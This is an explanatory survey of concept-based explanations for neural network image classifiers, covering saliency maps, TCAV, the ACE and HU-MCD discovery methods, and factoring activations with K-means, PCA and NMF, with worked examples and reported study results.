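# Automatic concept discovery for explaining neural network predictions

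## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation uses concepts that people already have words for, such as stripes, wheels or fur, to describe why a neural network made a prediction. Older methods rank individual pixels instead. In automatic concept discovery, an algorithm finds these concepts inside a trained network, without anyone listing or labelling them beforehand. Most of the early work dealt with image classifiers, which are still the easiest examples to understand.

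An image classifier takes in an image's pixels, computes a score for each class it can name, such as "zebra" or "cab", and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which calculates new numbers from the previous layer's output. The list of numbers that a layer computes for an input, or for a patch of it, is that layer's *activation*. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of the early experiments, a layer's output is a grid of width $w$ and height $h$ with $c$ numbers at every position. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) flattens this grid into one list of $w \times h \times c$ numbers. For example, an 8 by 8 grid with 100 numbers at each position becomes a list of 6,400 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 6,400-dimensional space.

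Training adjusts a neural network until its scores fit the labels, but nobody assigns a meaning to the activations in its intermediate layers. To study them, researchers split the network at a chosen layer $l$. The lower part, $f_l$, turns an input $x$ into the activation $f_l(x)$. The upper part, $h_{l,k}$, turns that activation into the score for class $k$.

### Saliency maps and their faults

A common way to explain a single image prediction is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture that marks how much each pixel mattered. In the simplest version the value at pixel $(a,b)$ is the derivative

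$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}},$$

that is, how fast the score for class $k$ changes as that one pixel changes. Later versions average or accumulate such derivatives to get a cleaner picture.

A map of this kind is a *local* explanation, meaning it covers one prediction on one image. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other, and ask how important ears are to the class "cat". To find out, someone would have to check many maps and keep a tally by eye. The map also doesn't show which property of the marked region mattered. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between where a model looks and what it has detected there. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean the model detected stripes, black-and-white colouring or the outline of a horse.

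*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether the maps depend on the network at all. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on random labels. The map should change in both cases, because the altered network has learned nothing about the images. According to a later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed both tests, and the others produced similar maps whether or not the network had learned anything.

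*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified that result by repeating the tests on purpose-built tasks with more than one object in each image. For instance, one network was trained to name a digit and another to name a shape. The maps highlighted the object that decided the label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, passed the tests. Some of the 2018 failures may therefore reflect the test images more than the methods. Both papers use the same standard, that a map should change when the model does.

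Separate evidence about human readers did more to motivate concepts. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. A network could learn to classify by the object, the caption, or both. To find out which it used, they tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the object. They then showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw four images at a time with their maps, rated how important the object and the caption had been to the model, and stated how confident they were.

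People using the saliency maps correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two saliency methods led people to the more important concept, the other did not.

Later papers have made this experiment's findings sound stronger. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) states that people given identical explanations confidently found evidence for contradictory conclusions. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) adds that people almost always answered correctly when given concept scores, although the original account describes only people looking at saliency maps. The published figures support the more modest reading that these people could not tell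 from these maps which cue the network used, and did not notice that they could not. Although this was one study of 50 people with two saliency methods, run by the developers of a rival method, 52% is a poor result for pictures meant to inform the viewer.

### What counts as a concept

In this literature, a *concept* is a unit of meaning that recurs across inputs and that the network represents internally. It can be a texture such as stripes, a part such as a wheel, or a whole object such as a face. Researchers have had trouble defining the term exactly. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully present. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems with, but it is so broad that the average brightness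 of a picture counts as a concept. The documentation of the software library *Interpreto* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which includes only interpretable features that the model uses in its computation.

Ghorbani and colleagues, whose paper introduced the discovery algorithm ACE, concede that a precise definition "is not easy" and give three requirements for a good concept instead:

- *Meaningfulness.* An example of the concept means something on its own. A single pixel does not, while a patch of pixels that shows a tyre does. Different people should also attach similar meanings to it.
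- *Coherency.* Examples of one concept look alike and look different from examples of other concepts. All the patches filed under "black and white stripes" should have black and white stripes.
- *Importance.* The concept's presence is necessary for the network to predict the class correctly. The object itself normally is, and the colour of the background normally is not.

They do not claim that the list is complete. Asking people can test meaningfulness and coherency, which concern human perception, but not importance, which concerns the network. A patch of asphalt can be easy to recognise yet make no difference to whether a network outputs "police van", and a direction inside the network can strongly affect the output even though nobody can say what it represents.

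### Testing a concept with TCAV

Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to calculate whether a concept matters to a network's predictions, such as whether stripes matter when it predicts "zebra". It is a *global* method because its result describes a whole class of images rather than one picture. Much of the later work on concept discovery reuses parts of TCAV.

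The analyst first collects examples of the concept, say photographs of striped objects, and a second set of photographs picked at random. The striped photographs need not be numerous or come from the network's training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search engine. The analyst then runs both sets through the network up to layer $l$ to get one activation for each photograph.

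Next the analyst trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space that separates the striped examples from the random ones as well as possible. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points toward the striped side. It is written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$. Moving an activation in this direction makes it more like the activations of striped things.

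Now comes the class. For each zebra image $x$, the analyst asks how the zebra score would respond if the image's activation moved a tiny step along the CAV. That rate of change is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

A computer evaluates the right-hand side. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives the rate at which the class score changes with each number in the activation, and its dot product with the CAV gives the rate of change in the concept's direction. In a toy layer with two numbers, a gradient of $(0.6, -0.3)$ and a CAV of $(0.8, 0.6)$ give $0.48 - 0.18 = 0.3$. The derivative is positive, so moving the activation slightly toward "striped" raises the zebra score for this image.

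The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative is positive. With $X_k$ for the set of images of class $k$,

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose the derivatives for four zebra images are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, take a score near 1 to mean that the concept pushes the prediction toward the class, a score near 0 to mean that it pushes the prediction away, and a score near 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect. Only the signs count, so the score would still be 0.75 if the last derivative were 40 instead of 0.4. Schnoor and colleagues show that relying only on signs makes the score unstable for concepts with derivatives close to zero.

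A classifier trained to separate one batch of random photographs from another will also produce a vector, but a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh random batch each time. A real concept should give similar scores in every run. They apply a two-sided t-test to the scores and keep the concept only if the test rejects a mean of 0.5, with a correction that halves the usual significance threshold. Yeh and colleagues describe the check as a comparison with the scores of random concepts, meaning CAVs whose "concept" photographs are themselves a random batch. The two versions should mostly agree, because Wenkmann and Garreau expect a random direction to score 0.5. In the zebra experiments, the test excluded "dotted", which had scored high at one layer by chance. "Striped" scored highest among the remaining concepts.

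The procedure gives two separate pieces of information that are easy to confuse. The accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer of the networks they studied, while objects and people became separable only in later layers. Only the derivatives indicate whether the class score responds to the concept. A network may encode the colour of the sky very clearly without using it to identify zebras.

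On the caption dataset, TCAV scores closely matched the approximate right answer given by accuracy tests. The object mattered more than the caption for cabs in all four networks, and for cucumbers the balance shifted with the share of wrong captions. The same paper applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. The signs that doctors look for scored high at grade 4. At grade 1, the network also responded to a type of aneurysm that belongs to more serious cases, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised on the study said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. A saliency map might have marked the same spots on one retina, but the doctor would have had to work out what they had in common across patients.

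The networks in those experiments are now old, but the calculation works on any model whose output has a gradient. Wenkmann and Garreau applied it to tables of census data, a small language model and models that combine images with text.

Using a concept activation vector (CAV) assumes that a single direction in activation space can represent a concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail. For example, training a network to distinguish tigers, lions, cows and zebras does not require it to place the two striped animals, tigers and zebras, on the same side of any flat boundary. If they sit in opposite corners of the activation space, the network may represent stripes consistently and still have no good CAV for them. The paper instead represents a concept by a region, which can consist of several clusters. Most discovery methods still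 use directions.

### Who chooses the concepts

TCAV explains a trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build concepts into the model from the start. A *concept bottleneck model*, as Koh and colleagues describe it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), predicts a list of concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concept predictions alone. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) gives the example of a model that decides between "apple" and "pear" using estimated probabilities, such as the probability that the picture contains something red. A user who sees that the model has got "red" wrong can correct it and get a new label, and Koh and colleagues found that such corrections raised accuracy substantially. The drawback is that someone has to choose the concepts before training and, in the standard version, label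 the training images with them. Crabbé and van der Schaar object that this assumes one knows in advance which concepts a task requires, which is least true of the tasks where an explanation would teach the most. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes an intermediate approach that adds a layer of CAVs to a trained network. It also warns of leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what their names suggest.

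Both approaches start from a person's list of concepts, which limits what anyone can learn from them. The number of possible concepts is unlimited, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out, and people may not think of the right ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, for example, TCAV gave "arms" a high score for the dumbbell class, which suggests that the network had partly learned to recognise dumbbells by the person lifting them. But an earlier technique for drawing what activates a neuron had already produced a picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached. If nobody had seen that picture, it is not obvious that anyone would have gathered 30 photographs of arms to test.

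Testing a long list of concepts does not remove the problem. Yeh and colleagues note that several concepts can each be mildly related to a prediction while the one that matters most is missing from the list, and a TCAV score does not show that it is missing. A longer list also takes more work, since each concept needs its own set of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau count an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concepts.

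Examples can also share features the analyst didn't intend. When Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties. The vector represents whatever the photographs have in common inside the network, even if that differs from the concept the analyst named.

As Kůr and colleagues describe it, a method like TCAV starts with a concept that a person has specified and looks for a function of the activations that matches it. An automatic discovery method instead starts with the activations of many images or patches, looks for groups or directions that recur among them, and estimates how much each one contributes to the predictions. People then look at the images in which each candidate concept is strongest and decide what, if anything, to call it.

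## How ACE finds concepts by clustering image segments

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) automates the collection of example pictures for each concept, which TCAV leaves to the analyst. It cuts photographs from one class into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations, and gives each group to TCAV as the examples of one candidate concept. Ghorbani and colleagues used it to explain Inception-V3, a convolutional image classifier widely used at the time. They applied it to 100 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The steps below use the ImageNet class "police van" as an example.

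### From photographs to clusters

ACE begins with 50 random training photographs of police vans. SLIC, a fast segmentation algorithm, divides each photograph into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It runs three times per photograph, aiming for 15, 50 and then 80 segments. The average segment covers about 7% of the photograph in the first run and may contain a whole window, while in the last run it covers a little over 1% and may contain only paint or tarmac. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the three sizes to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. Each photograph gives about 145 segments in total, so 50 photographs give about 7,250.

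Inception-V3 accepts images of only one size, so ACE has to turn every segment into a full-sized image. In the main text of the 2019 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues write that they resize the segment without keeping its proportions. In the appendix, they write that they pad it with grey, at a pixel value of 117.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. The two descriptions are compatible if ACE does both, which is how Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues describe it in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025). They write that ACE crops the photograph around the segment, fills the rest of the crop with an average colour, and resizes the result. A tyre therefore becomes a large picture of a tyre with four grey corners. A roughly square segment of average size from the finest segmentation ends up almost nine times as wide and as tall as it was in the photograph.

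ACE then runs the 7,250 new images through the network up to a late layer called "mixed_8" and records their activations. It treats two segments $s_i$ and $s_j$ as similar if the straight-line distance between their activations is small:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \lVert f_l(s_i) - f_l(s_j) \rVert_2 .$$

The clustering relies on an earlier finding that distances in the final layers of networks trained on ImageNet are a good measure of how similar two pictures look to people. The choice of layer is a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and thought "mixed_8" gave the best balance.

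To group the segments, ACE uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with $K = 25$. The algorithm places 25 centres in activation space, assigns every segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Writing $a_i$ for the activation of segment $i$ and $\mu_j$ for centre $j$, it searches for centres that make this total small:

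$$\sum_{i=1}^{7250} \; \min_{j \in \{1,\dots,25\}} \lVert a_i - \mu_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that don't need the number of clusters in advance. One of them, Affinity Propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters and needed a second round of clustering to merge them. They report that K-means followed by trimming worked best, but give no figures for the comparison.

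### Which clusters count as concepts

ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each of the 25 cluster centres, so it keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments and discards at least 86%. The reasoning is that a segment far from its centre is either meaningless or an example of another concept that is too rare in this class to form its own cluster.

ACE also drops whole clusters. With 50 photographs, a cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

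- its segments come from more than half of the photographs, which means at least 26;
- its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, which means at least 13, and it has more than 50 segments;
- it has more than 100 segments.

Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so a cluster of asphalt segments passes the filter easily. If one van stands on grass, the grass segments from that photograph may form a tight cluster, but the filter will probably remove it because grass is uncommon in the class.

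The appendix gives the trimming first and the conditions afterwards, but in that order only the first condition would have any effect, because a cluster trimmed to 40 segments can never have more than 50, let alone 100. The sizes probably refer to the clusters before trimming, and the 40 nearest segments serve only as examples for the later steps. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* fits this reading, since it cites ACE as the precedent for counting only clusters with more than 50 segments. If so, the size limits are lenient, since an average cluster is almost three times the size that the last condition requires. In principle, that condition could even admit a cluster from a single photograph, which supplies 145 segments, although the network would have to represent more than 100 of them similarly.

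The settings also vary from one use of ACE to another, so anyone comparing two sets of results needs to know which settings produced them. The example command in the instructions for the released code, *ACE* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), explains the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, an older network, at a layer called "mixed4c". It sets a minimum of 30 images and a maximum of 50, whereas the paper uses 40. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for browsing ACE's concepts. The system keeps the 50 photographs and the three segmentations but uses "mixed4c" and 10 clusters.

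ACE then computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the cluster in place of the photographs an analyst would have collected. Forty examples should be plenty, since Ghorbani and colleagues note that TCAV works well with 10 to 20. TCAV also needs sets of random images for comparison. The released instructions recommend more than 20 random sets and use 40 in the example, far fewer than the 500 repetitions typical in the original TCAV experiments.

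For the class "police van", ACE outputs a list of clusters ranked by TCAV score. The clusters have no names, so a person looks at the segments in each one and decides what they show, such as tyres.

### What ACE found in Inception-V3

Tyres and the police logo were among the most important concepts for police vans, and asphalt was unimportant. The conditions on cluster size and frequency test only whether a concept is common in the photographs, so ACE needs the last step to identify common concepts, such as asphalt, that are unimportant.

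For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. Training on such images does little to discourage a network from relying on clothing. An analyst using TCAV alone would have had to think of testing for jerseys. The result also suggests checking whether the network fails on a photograph of a ball on an empty court. The ranking is less informative about the size of the effect, because TCAV counts only whether a concept raises or lowers the class score, not by how much.

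ACE sometimes split a single object into parts. For carousels, it found separate clusters for the lights, the poles and the seats, and the lights mattered more than the seats. Treating the carousel as one concept would have hidden this difference.

ACE analyses each class separately, so it can find the same concept under several classes. Huang and colleagues give the example of white fur, which appears for both white wolves and Samoyeds, a breed of white dog. They added a step that clusters the concepts from all classes together. The overlap can help explain a mistake, because a network that relies on white fur for both classes may confuse them. But the number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

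### Where the method breaks

ACE depends on the quality of its segments. SLIC groups pixels by colour and position, so it may merge part of a white van with the pale wall behind it, or split one logo into several pieces. Better segmentation networks existed in 2019, but they took more computing power, and most could not segment an image at several levels of detail. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns meaningless or incoherent concepts, but say that none of these ranked in the top five for any of the 100 classes.

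Clustering can also split one concept or merge two, because k-means returns 25 clusters regardless of how many concepts a class contains. ACE once returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them. They suggest adjusting the segmentation and other settings for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

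The ocean example is hard to resolve because the similarity measure comes from a neural network, and in these experiments it was the same network that ACE was explaining. If the purpose is to learn what Inception-V3 treats as alike, its own activations are the right place to look, and a person's idea of similarity could hide the answer. But when a cluster looks strange, the cluster alone doesn't show whether the network does group those segments together, which would be a real finding, or the segmentation and clustering went wrong.

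A more serious problem is that the segments do not resemble anything in the training data. Inception-V3 learned from whole photographs, in which wheels are attached to vehicles and have roads under them. When it is given a greatly enlarged tyre on a flat grey background, its activation may partly reflect the grey area, the outline of the cut or the distorted proportions. Ghorbani and colleagues chose this grey because it becomes zero when Inception-V3 rescales its input. But the grey area still has a sharp edge where it meets the tyre, and Grobrügge and colleagues point out that many supposedly neutral fill colours bias a model's predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues accept part of this criticism, noting that their similarity measure works best with networks that tolerate changes of scale and proportion.

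The same problem could affect the TCAV scores. According to the released instructions, the random sets consist of ordinary images from the dataset. The linear classifier that produces the CAV therefore has to separate grey-edged, enlarged segments from whole photographs, and could do so partly by detecting the grey edges. The CAV would then represent a mixture of "tyre" and "cut-out segment". *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a variant of ACE that avoids this mismatch by preparing the random images the same way as the concept images.

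SPACE is for factory inspection, where size can determine whether a hole in a metal part is a defect or belongs there. Enlarging the hole destroys that information. SPACE cuts square patches, keeps those that a saliency map marks as important, and tiles each one to fill the image. This preserves the features' original size but creates artificial seams between the tiles. In one comparison on industrial images, ACE's best run returned ten valid concepts on average, of which only half were meaningful, while two runs of SPACE each returned a single concept that matched the intended one. SPACE's developers ran this comparison on the kind of images they designed it for, so it is better evidence about ACE on factory parts than about ACE on ImageNet.

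*FACE* (2025) reports a test of ACE on ordinary photographs, using 10,000 ImageNet images and ResNet-34, another image classifier. The test measured how predictions changed when concepts were added or removed, and ACE's concepts did substantially worse than those of methods that factor the activations. The paper attributes this to artefacts at the segment borders and the breaking up of objects into fragments, an explanation it takes from earlier work by Fel and colleagues. The comparison did not test that explanation separately, and ACE also differs from the factoring methods in its clustering and its importance scores, either of which could have contributed.

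Finally, ACE does not estimate how much it leaves out. It discards most of the segments and some of the clusters, and the top concepts might account for nearly all of the network's evidence for "police van" or for a small part of it.

### HU-MCD: better segments and no grey filling

Grobrügge and colleagues designed Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (HU-MCD) to fix several of these faults. Like ACE, it segments images and clusters the segments. It also borrows from an earlier method, Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), which works on positions in a layer's grid instead of image segments.

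HU-MCD segments images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM) instead of SLIC. SAM is a large neural network trained partly on human-annotated outlines. It can outline a wheel or a window in a photograph without special training for that kind of object. HU-MCD uses the most detailed set of outlines available for each photograph and ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the photograph.

It then has to obtain an activation for each segment without cropping, enlarging or filling it. For this it adapts layer masking, a technique that Balasubramanian and Feizi published in 2023. The network receives the original photograph and a mask that marks which pixels belong to the segment. At each layer, the technique updates the mask and discards the values that depend only on pixels outside the segment. The tyre keeps its size, proportions and position, and the network behaves roughly as if the image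 were tyre-shaped.

A segment's edges are difficult to handle because a convolutional layer computes each value from a small window of its input. In the first layer of ResNet50, the network in these experiments, the window is 7 by 7 pixels. At the edge of the tyre, it covers pixels both inside and outside the segment. Discarding all such values shrinks the segment at every layer until little remains, but keeping them lets in information about the hidden surroundings. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore pad the edge with averages of the nearest visible pixels. But SAM's outlines follow objects so closely that this padding could turn an accurately cut tyre into a uniform patch with no visible shape.

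Grobrügge and colleagues therefore let the first layer process the whole photograph and begin masking after it. The activation then includes a narrow band of real surroundings, which preserves the outline of the tyre. With a large background segment, the same band would reveal the shape of the object the mask is supposed to hide, so if a segment covers more than 25% of the image, they shrink it by the width of the window. They call this a pragmatic solution and accept that it has flaws.

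HU-MCD uses sparse subspace clustering, which groups activations that lie in the same low-dimensional part of the activation space. The number of clusters for each class equals the average number of segments that SAM finds in a photograph of that class, which gives 11 clusters for airliners and 20 for police vans.

Each cluster then becomes a subspace, a set of several directions, instead of the single direction that ACE gives to TCAV. The contributions of all the concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts miss, add up exactly to the class score, which provides an estimate that ACE lacks of how much the concepts explain. HU-MCD measures completeness using the weights of the network's final layer, while the more common definition uses the accuracy that the concepts can recover. Completeness ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans among the ten classes tested, so even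 for police vans the concepts left about a fifth unexplained.

#### The user study and the other tests

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ten ImageNet classes, using 400 training photographs per class for HU-MCD. Forty-one people recruited online completed the study. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each represented by example images. Participants had to choose the concept the region belonged to, and could pick up to three, or none if nothing seemed to fit. They also marked which of the five concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words. Each person answered five questions per method, giving 205 answers for each.

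| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants could recognise | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable concepts with a description of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

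Random guessing would give about 20% in the first row. HU-MCD's advantage over both other methods is large in that row and statistically significant in every row for which the paper reports a test. ACE did better than MCD at the matching task even though participants recognised slightly fewer of its concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts within a class often resembled one another, so people could recognise each one but not tell them apart. The last row supports this, because participants used more similar words for different MCD concepts.

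The study excluded participants who scored below 20%, which probably raised the figures for all three methods. A more important limitation is that HU-MCD differed from ACE in its segments, masking, clustering and number of photographs, so the results do not show how much each change helped. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM with making the concepts easier to distinguish. This is plausible, since participants judged pictures of segments and SAM's segments have cleaner outlines, but no participants saw HU-MCD with SLIC segments.

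They also tested whether the concepts mattered to the network by hiding or revealing them in order of importance in 500 validation images. HU-MCD did better than ACE both when concepts were hidden and when they were revealed. When the test began with a fully hidden image and revealed concepts one at a time, ACE's ordering was hardly better than random. HU-MCD's lead over MCD was smaller in this version, and at some points the two were level.

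To assess the masking separately, Grobrügge and colleagues reran these tests with grey filling instead of HU-MCD's layer masking, once with the segment at its original size and once with it cropped and enlarged as in ACE. Both versions did worse than layer masking, which is good evidence that the unnatural segments harm the explanations. The two grey versions performed about equally, which surprised the researchers. A small segment at its original size is undistorted but surrounded by a lot of grey, while a cropped segment has little grey but a false size and shape. The two kinds of damage may be about equally harmful, although the test cannot measure either one alone.

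HU-MCD also found a suspicious concept for "tailed frog", a cluster of human hands, which presumably formed because people often hold frogs up to photograph them.

HU-MCD shares some of ACE's weaknesses. It can still produce incoherent clusters, and its similarity measure still comes from the network. Its importance scores require a layer from which only linear operations lead to the class score, which in practice restricts the experiments to the end of the network. Both methods can find a concept only if it occupies a region that the segmentation algorithm cuts out. SAM outlines things that people would recognise as objects or parts. If a network relies on something without such an outline, such as faint noise across the whole photograph or the arrangement of several objects, no segment corresponds to it and clustering cannot recover it.

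## Finding concepts by factoring the activations of a layer

Factoring a layer's activations can find concepts without a segmentation algorithm. It can also find several concepts in one patch, whereas ACE assigns each segment to exactly one. These methods find a small set of directions in activation space whose weighted sums approximate all the activations. Each direction is a candidate concept, and its weight for a patch measures how strongly the concept is present there.

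### The common form

Suppose a layer computes $d$ numbers for each patch of an image, and an analyst has the activations of $n$ patches. Stacking them as rows gives a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Factoring means approximating $A$ as a product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx ZD, \qquad \text{so that for patch } i: \quad a_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{ik}\, d_k .$$

$D$ is the dictionary, and each of its $K$ rows is a concept direction $d_k$. Each row of $Z$ contains the concept coefficients for one patch. The algorithm chooses both matrices to make the squared error $\lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2$ small. This error is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of $A$ and $ZD$. If $K$ is 25 and each activation has 2,048 numbers, the algorithm cannot copy the activations, so it has to find directions that many patches share.

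Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that several discovery methods solve this same problem and differ only in their constraints:

- *K-means*, the clustering algorithm in ACE, requires every row of $Z$ to contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The rows of $D$ are the cluster centres.
- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) requires the directions to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another, or $DD^\top = I$. The coefficients can be positive or negative.
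- *Non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either $Z$ or $D$.

A small example shows how much the constraint matters. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers for each patch: $(4, 0)$ for a tyre, $(0, 2)$ for tarmac, and $(3, 0.5)$ for a tyre with a strip of tarmac below it.

With $K = 2$, K-means groups the third patch with the first and places their centre at $(3.5, 0.25)$. Both patches now have the coefficients $(1, 0)$, so the tarmac in the third patch has disappeared from the description. NMF can use the directions $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ and rebuild the third patch exactly:

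$$0.75 \times (4, 0) + 0.25 \times (0, 2) = (3, 0.5).$$

PCA usually subtracts the average patch first, which here is about $(2.33, 0.83)$. The three patches happen to lie on a straight line, so PCA can rebuild them from the average and a single direction proportional to $(2, -1)$. The amounts of $(2, -1)$ are 0.83 for the tyre, −1.17 for the tarmac and 0.33 for the mixed patch. This representation is compact, but the direction means "more tyre and less tarmac", and neither concept has a direction of its own.

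The same differences appear in real networks. For a given $K$, no other linear method can achieve a lower squared error than PCA. But Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that PCA finds directions in which activations vary, so it may miss a dog's head if the head appears in every picture of the class "dog". PCA can also reconstruct activations that the network could never produce. Many convolutional networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but PCA's reconstructions can contain negative numbers. K-means stays close to real activations because every centre is an average of them, but it cannot describe a patch that contains two concepts.

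NMF can only add concepts together. If one direction contributes too much, another cannot cancel the excess, so NMF tends to find directions that represent separate parts. However, it requires activations without negative numbers. ReLU outputs are never negative, but many other layers have negative activations.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images for each class. These are the results for the second-to-last layer of ResNet50:

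| | K-means | PCA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the size of the activations | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients equal to zero | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Change in the directions between subsets of the images | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

NMF's error is almost as low as PCA's, and its concepts are much more stable. The rankings of the three methods by error and by stability were the same in the other two networks tested, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. However, even with PCA, which has the lowest error, the part of the activations that the concepts fail to rebuild is more than half as large as the activations. The K-means sparsity of 0.95 implies about 20 concepts per class, which evidently leave out a lot of what this layer computes.

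### ICE: one row for every position in the grid

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, a method that replaces ACE's segments with the positions in a layer's grid. ICE runs the images of one class through the network and records the output of the last convolutional layer. For ResNet50, this output is normally a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. ICE treats every position as a separate patch, so 100 images give a matrix with 4,900 rows. The network processes only whole photographs, so nothing has to be cut out, enlarged or filled with grey.

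ICE then factors the matrix. In the notation used here,

$$A = ZD + U,$$

where $U$ is the part that the concepts fail to rebuild. For a new image, ICE keeps $D$ fixed and solves only for the coefficients. The coefficients of one concept at all 49 positions form a small heatmap, which ICE enlarges to the size of the photograph. To illustrate a concept, it picks the images with the highest average coefficient and highlights the regions where the rescaled heatmap exceeds 0.5.

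Because $ZD$ has the same shape as the original activations, ICE can feed it into the rest of the network and compare the resulting prediction with the original one. The word "invertible" in the title refers to this step. ACE does not allow this comparison because it has no way to turn its clusters back into a prediction.

Zhang and colleagues ran this check with K-means, PCA and NMF on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 200 bird species, using between 5 and 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best and K-means worst. NMF was nearly as good as PCA, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the activations with their PCA or NMF approximations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%. The test was fairly lenient, because they counted only the top five classes as possible answers and used a separate dictionary for each class.

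They still recommend NMF, because people found PCA's concepts harder to interpret. In a study with 157 participants, people matched a highlighted region to the right ResNet50 concept 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with K-means and 38% with PCA. NMF beat PCA in all three combinations of network and dataset, but its lead over K-means was statistically significant in only one.

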